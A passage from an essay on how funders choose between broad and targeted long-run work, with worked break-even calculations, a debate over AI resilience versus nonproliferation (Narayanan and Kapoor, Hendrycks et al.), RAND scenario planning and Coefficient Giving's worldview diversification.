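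The rate r depends on the kind of change. Tarsney expects it to be higher for reforms to institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later generations can undo such reforms or introduce them themselves. If r is a hundred times as high for a reform, then in the simple formula the reform has to produce a hundred times as much expected benefit per year (p × v) to be worth as much as preventing extinction.

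## Which interventions each view favours

Forecasters lose accuracy within decades, and later events can undo what a funder achieves. Advocates of broad work conclude that funders should strengthen whatever will help later generations solve problems nobody can foresee today.

### Planners in 1500 and 1800

Beckstead imagines someone in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to make the best use of fast long-distance communication. Designing a telephone would be pointless, since this person has no idea how one might work. But they could become a teacher or resist political and religious threats to science, and so help the people who would eventually know enough to build one.

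The EA Forum wiki quotes a similar story by the essayist Gwern Branwen. In it, a planner in England in 1500 decides that preventing the end of humanity matters most and spends his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, which achieves nothing. If he had worked, invested or done science instead, he would have added a little to the growth that later paid for vaccines and space programmes.

Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, adds a reason why his altruist in 1800 should have promoted peace and good institutions. The altruist lacked most of modern economics, biology and probability theory, so he would almost certainly have chosen the wrong specific issue. Tomasik doubts that people today could do much better at choosing a specific cause when looking more than a few decades ahead.

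All three writers knew how history turned out. Without that hindsight, a planner in 1500 might have funded astrology to promote knowledge, or strengthened the king to improve institutions. Economic growth also led to nuclear weapons, so Gwern's planner would have increased both the danger he feared and the means of reducing it.

Gwern's planner fails because he picks an imaginary danger. In 1500, people knew that plague was a real one. The port of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, had made travellers from infected places wait outside the city since 1377. Paying for more quarantine stations would have been targeted work, and it would have saved lives. The thought experiments are a good argument against guessing at unknown dangers, but a weak one against working on dangers already identified.

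### How much money broad work already gets

Ord argues in *The Precipice* that comparisons with earlier centuries may be misleading. Most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed only since the mid-twentieth century. People can now work on preventing nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which nobody could have done in 1500.

This reply works as long as the known technologies remain the main dangers. In 1935, a careful list of dangerous technologies would probably have left out nuclear weapons, which the United States used in war ten years later. Ord's point therefore supports targeted work on the next few decades better than it supports targeted work on the year 2300. But if civilisation has to survive the next few decades to have any long-run future, that may be enough reason for a funder to support targeted work.

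Ord also points out that broad work receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work on existential risk. Governments already spend heavily on schools and science. He concludes that people who reasonably disagree about the merits of the two kinds of work should still favour giving extra money to targeted work.

Suppose broad work gets 10,000 times as much money as targeted work, and within each kind, every doubling of spending adds the same benefit. A small extra donation then does more good in broad work only if doubling all broad spending would do more than 10,000 times as much good as doubling all targeted spending.

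Returns may diminish more slowly than that. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, ten times the money would do only about twice as much good. If this held at every scale, each tenfold increase in spending would cut the effect of an extra dollar to a fifth, and a 10,000-fold increase would cut it to 1/625. Neglect would still count heavily in favour of targeted work, though this calculation applies Karnofsky's guess far outside the range he had in mind, which was tens of millions of dollars a year.

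However, total spending on a field is a poor guide to how neglected a particular project is. The world spends trillions of dollars on education, but research into which school reforms improve political judgement may get almost nothing. Ord's ratio is little help to a funder choosing between that research and an equally neglected vaccine project.

### The break-even probability

A funder can work out how likely a future must be for a targeted grant to be the better choice. In the earlier example of three grants, targeted grant A yields 100, 10 and 0 units in futures 1, 2 and 3, and broad grant C yields 40, 35 and 30.

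Let p be the probability of future 1, the one that suits A, and suppose the other two futures are equally likely. Outside future 1, A yields 5 units on average and C yields 32.5. A has the higher expected value if

100p + 5(1 − p) > 40p + 32.5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 60p > 27.5(1 − p), so A is better once p exceeds 27.5/87.5, or about 31%.

If other donors have already funded the best broad projects, and another grant to C therefore achieves only half as much in every future, the condition becomes 80p > 11.25(1 − p) and the threshold falls to about 12%. On Karnofsky's guess, spending on a field has to rise only about 2.7 times to halve the effect of an extra dollar.

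| Chance of future 1 | Expected value of A | Expected value of C | Expected value of C after crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.5 | 33.3 | 16.6 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 34.0 | 17.0 |
| One third | 36.7 | 35.0 | 17.5 |
| 60% | 62.0 | 37.0 | 18.5 |

A funder who gives all three futures the same probability has the widest view this example allows. Even without crowding, she should still choose the targeted grant, because its large advantage in the future it suits best slightly outweighs its disadvantage in the other two. This holds even though she thinks that future probably won't happen.

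The general rule is

threshold = L / (G + L)

where G is the targeted grant's advantage in its own future and L is the broad grant's average advantage in the others. If one adviser gives future 1 a 40% chance and another gives it 80%, both should choose A, as long as they want to maximise expected value rather than guarantee a minimum result in every future.

The more futures there are, the more A must yield in its favoured future to beat C. If there were twenty equally likely futures, and the average payoffs outside A's favoured one stayed the same, A would have to yield more than about 560 units in that future, or about 234 with crowding. A wide view therefore doesn't rule out targeted work, provided its payoff is large enough.

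Crowding matters even more if the foundation can also choose grant B, the targeted grant that yields 5, 60 and 5 units. If futures 2 and 3 are equally likely, the crowded version of C is never the best of the three. B is best when future 1 has less than about a 22% chance, and A is best above that. Broad work is best only if future 3, where neither targeted grant does much, is very likely. If futures 1 and 2 are equally likely, future 3 must have more than about a 71% chance.

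Confidence about the future doesn't guarantee that targeted work is better, either. A funder may be confident about which danger is coming but have no good project for dealing with it. Suppose future 2 has a 90% chance, the others have 5% each, and nobody has thought of grant B. C is then worth 35 units and A only 14.

### Resilience or restriction

Governments face a similar choice over the misuse of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They recommend resilience, which means preparing many parts of society to limit harm when something goes wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, which means restricting who can obtain advanced AI, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download.

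Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation is brittle. If safety depends on limiting who has a capability, one stolen model can end the protection. Restrictions also leave fewer models on the market, so more services depend on each one and share its flaws. In the 2000s, for example, malicious programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

They don't try to settle the question with probabilities, because they think estimates of AI risk have no sound basis. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

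In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They argue that limits on nuclear weapons were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and they see no such bottleneck for AI. The main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. A government that wanted to lengthen that lead would have to control which models companies and researchers could release, and tighten those controls as AI improved.

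They would rather use those months to prepare. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers in the long run because they had better access to their own software. An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes such an attack harder whether or not AI helped to plan it.

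Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was dangerous, with teenagers able to bring down major websites. They also think many schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended now.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* for restricting access to AI. They would share a technology widely if it favoured defenders, but they think AI often favours attackers where the harm could be greatest. An engineered virus could spread while researchers were still looking for a treatment. In software, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders missed, and power and water companies may leave flaws in place for years because they can't shut down to install a fix or because the supplier has gone out of business.

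Hendrycks and colleagues see a physical bottleneck in AI chips, which few companies can make. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the computing power used to create a model and its performance on standard tests. They want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licences for sales, records of every transfer and inspections to catch smugglers. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft.

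Controls on chips can make it harder to train a powerful new model, but they do much less to stop someone from using an existing open-weight model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison between chips and uranium.

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation plan at terrorists and small hostile states. They rely on deterrence against great powers, expecting each power to sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens its survival. China's potential to match American models within months is therefore not a decisive objection to the plan. The objection becomes much stronger if Chinese or American companies then release those models to everyone.

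### Whether resilience depends on slow progress

Kapoor and Narayanan assume in their argument about jobs that companies adopt new technology slowly. They acknowledge in the follow-up that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker has no organisation to reform before using a new tool. Their case for resilience depends instead on whether defenders can keep up with attackers.

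Very fast progress could prevent that. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made AI research as a whole only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take one year. A hospital that needs two years to replace its old software would then face attackers whose tools had improved by an amount that would normally take twenty years.

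Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups, and most of the policies don't require AI to advance slowly.

| Group | Examples | If AI advances very fast |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful, but may take effect too late |
| Building the capacity to respond | Risk research, technical experts in government | Still useful if ready in time |
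| Direct defences | Early warnings, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful, but may not be enough |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open model releases, competing regulators | Could make a superintelligent AI harder to control |

The last column partly reflects their own judgement. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies and concede that the fourth could be dangerous if AI became superintelligent. They still recommend pursuing the fourth cautiously while preparing to change course.

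Whether resilience is robust also depends on the standard. The first three groups pass if a policy only has to do no harm when its assumptions fail. But if it has to keep harm below some acceptable level, all three might fail in a fast transition. For example, a better warning system doesn't help much if nobody has time to respond.

Open releases are the hardest policy to defend on either standard, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Suppose releasing a model would do 10 units of good if AI advances slowly and 200 units of harm if it advances fast. The release has a positive expected value only if the chance of fast progress is below about 5%. If the harm were only 20 units, that limit would be about 33%.

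Restriction isn't robust either. If AI advances slowly, strict limits could leave a few companies with great economic power while adding little safety. Governments can repeal export controls more easily than they can recall a model, but Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency powers would become permanent.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, questions the comparison with electricity. It argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't show that AI resembles earlier inventions. It also challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, citing a Forecasting Research Institute extrapolation in which AI matches the best human forecasters by mid-2027. To refute the prediction, AI would have to clearly beat those forecasters, not just match them.

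The same author accepts that resilience and decentralisation may be good policies even if AI is nothing like a normal technology. A funder can therefore reject Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast and still fund many of the same defences.

The two approaches can also work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. Such a delay protects people only if someone uses the time to repair software or improve screening.

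They also explain why governments may choose restriction anyway. An American president can restrict a few companies by executive order, while resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. This is also a weakness in their proposal, because a robust policy protects nobody if the government never carries it out. Private donors could do part of the work, for example by paying experts to find flaws in hospital software.

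### When to act

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of trying to settle when AGI will arrive. RAND published their review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, in April. Language models did the primary drafting, while the researchers directed the work, checked facts and revised the text.

One recommendation is to first fund work that is valuable in every scenario. For governments, this includes technical expertise and the ability to test AI models. The case for other policies depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Strict near-term safety rules make most sense if it is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes most sense if it is far away.

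Sarma and colleagues also match the timing of each policy to its subject:

| Subject | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security | When a test reveals a dangerous capability, even before the model is on sale | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, skills and infrastructure | Continuously | Programmes take years, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
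| Jobs and wages | When employment, pay or productivity changes | Governments can measure these effects and adjust their response |

As for the last row, a government can wait for evidence before paying extra unemployment benefits, but setting up the payment system takes years. If AI replaced many workers at once, there might also be too few new jobs for retraining to help.

On security, Sarma and colleagues advise planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. They think an unexpected dangerous capability would be much worse than building testing facilities too early. The break-even formula uses the same reasoning. If preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm, it is worth funding when the chance of needing it exceeds 2%.

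They also give the opposing argument that almost any precaution looks worthwhile if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, and that some losses from caution are hard to see because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. The 2% threshold would be too low if it left out such losses.

The review suggests reconsidering plans that assume late arrival if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues prefer to use these signs for regular reassessment rather than as triggers for automatic responses. AI has already passed many professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without a dramatic change in policy. Regular reassessment avoids mistakes caused by responding automatically, but it makes a warning easier to ignore.

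They advise research funders to pay for better forecasting and better tests of AI. This information is most valuable to a funder close to a break-even point. In the example with grants A and C, without crowding, a perfect forecast of whether future 1 will happen is worth about 18 units to a funder who initially gives that future a probability of one third. It is worth only about 3 units to one who initially gives it 5%, because she would probably choose C anyway.

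Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposed investments wouldn't be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines. A funder who takes those timelines seriously therefore also needs some projects that could work within months.

### How Coefficient Giving divides its money

Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides money between several views instead of choosing one. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defines a worldview as a set of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. The organisation uses four:

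- Global health and wellbeing favours measurable improvements, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk concentrates on unlikely events that could cause extraordinary harm.
- Scientific and technological progress aims at discoveries that build on one another.
- The animal-inclusive worldview also counts the welfare of animals.

Much of the work on catastrophic risks is targeted, while support for scientific progress is usually broad. The organisation can therefore fund both without deciding how wide the future is. But its worldviews also differ in their values, and better forecasts can't resolve those differences.

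Karnofsky's 2016 comparison of two kinds of charity shows how large these differences can be. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life became 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 years of hen life. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should then think the campaigns did 10,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charity, while someone who thinks hens don't matter should think they did none.

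Coefficient Giving divides money among worldviews mainly according to how credible it finds each one, rather than converting their values to a common scale. It accepts that this won't maximise its impact by any single standard.

Karnofsky also argued that dividing money can make sense on expected value alone. He imagined ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a basic budget produces 5 units of value in the best worldview and 1 unit in each of the others, and ten times that budget produces only twice as much. Putting ten basic budgets into the best worldview yields 10 units, while giving one to each worldview yields 14. Under these assumptions, concentrating all the money does more good only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

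Karnofsky's division of funding among worldviews makes sense only if they have roughly similar expected value. That is a serious limit, since some people think preventing extinction is thousands of times as valuable as anything else. Karnofsky had no formal proof that they were wrong, but all things considered, he thought the plausible worldviews met the condition. His division is a poor model for a foundation that disagrees.

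In an earlier update, Open Philanthropy suggested treating worldviews as agents that can make deals with one another. For instance, supporters of work on catastrophic risks might accept less money in an ordinary year in return for more when an outstanding project appears. It also planned to set aside some money for practical purposes that none of its worldviews directly implied. It expected the process to require many difficult judgements, and Coefficient Giving still does not claim to have a precise formula.

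Its shares can change quickly. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above the previous year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports that over $400 million in grants went to improving the lives of people and farm animals, roughly two fifths of the total if both figures count money in the same way.

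In December 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced in July that Coefficient Giving had raised this to $1 billion, about as much as it directed in total the year before. The organisation calls the commitment a one-off surge. It expects much more philanthropic money for this kind of work in future, and wants charities to grow enough to use it. If the money doesn't arrive, some may have to shrink again.

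Most donors have less reason to diversify. Coefficient Giving says smaller donors, and people who strongly favour one worldview, may do well to concentrate on a single area. A person giving $1,000 won't use up the best opportunities in any field, so she doesn't need to move on to weaker ones.

### Choices under each view

A funder may hold several of the views in the table at once. For example, she might be unsure when AI will arrive but confident that it will favour attackers.

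| View | Work it favours | Main way the choice could fail | What would change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The course of technology is largely fixed | Preparing for new technologies and speeding up protective ones | People could have prevented a harmful technology, but nobody tried | Capable developers give up a very profitable technology for many years |
| Transformative AI will probably arrive early | Quick safety work with today's companies and officials | AI arrives late, and valuable slow projects never began | Slower progress, or a slow project that is several times better |
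| AI could arrive within a wide range of dates | A mixture of quick and slow projects | Too little is ready when AI arrives | Strong evidence for a narrow range of dates |
| The future will be very good or very bad | Preventing extinction and other permanent catastrophes | Humanity survives but achieves little of what it could | Evidence that surviving civilisations differ greatly and that people can influence them |
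| Many different lasting outcomes are possible | Better values and institutions, and delaying lock-in | Later generations undo the changes, or would have made them anyway | Evidence that most civilisations converge |
| Nobody can agree on the probabilities | Robust plans that can change | Planners leave out the future that matters most | Agreement that a probability is above or below the break-even point |
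| Nobody can tell what helps in the long run | Helping people in ways whose effects are foreseeable | Funders neglect a long-run danger they could have reduced | A reliable method for judging long-run effects |
| AI will advance slowly enough for defenders to adapt | Resilience, including wide access to AI | Attackers improve faster than defenders | AI takes over most AI research, or defenders fall behind |
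| AI will advance fast and favour attackers | Restricting chips and models while building defences | A model leaks, or a few companies gain too much power | Defenders keep up even when powerful models are freely available |
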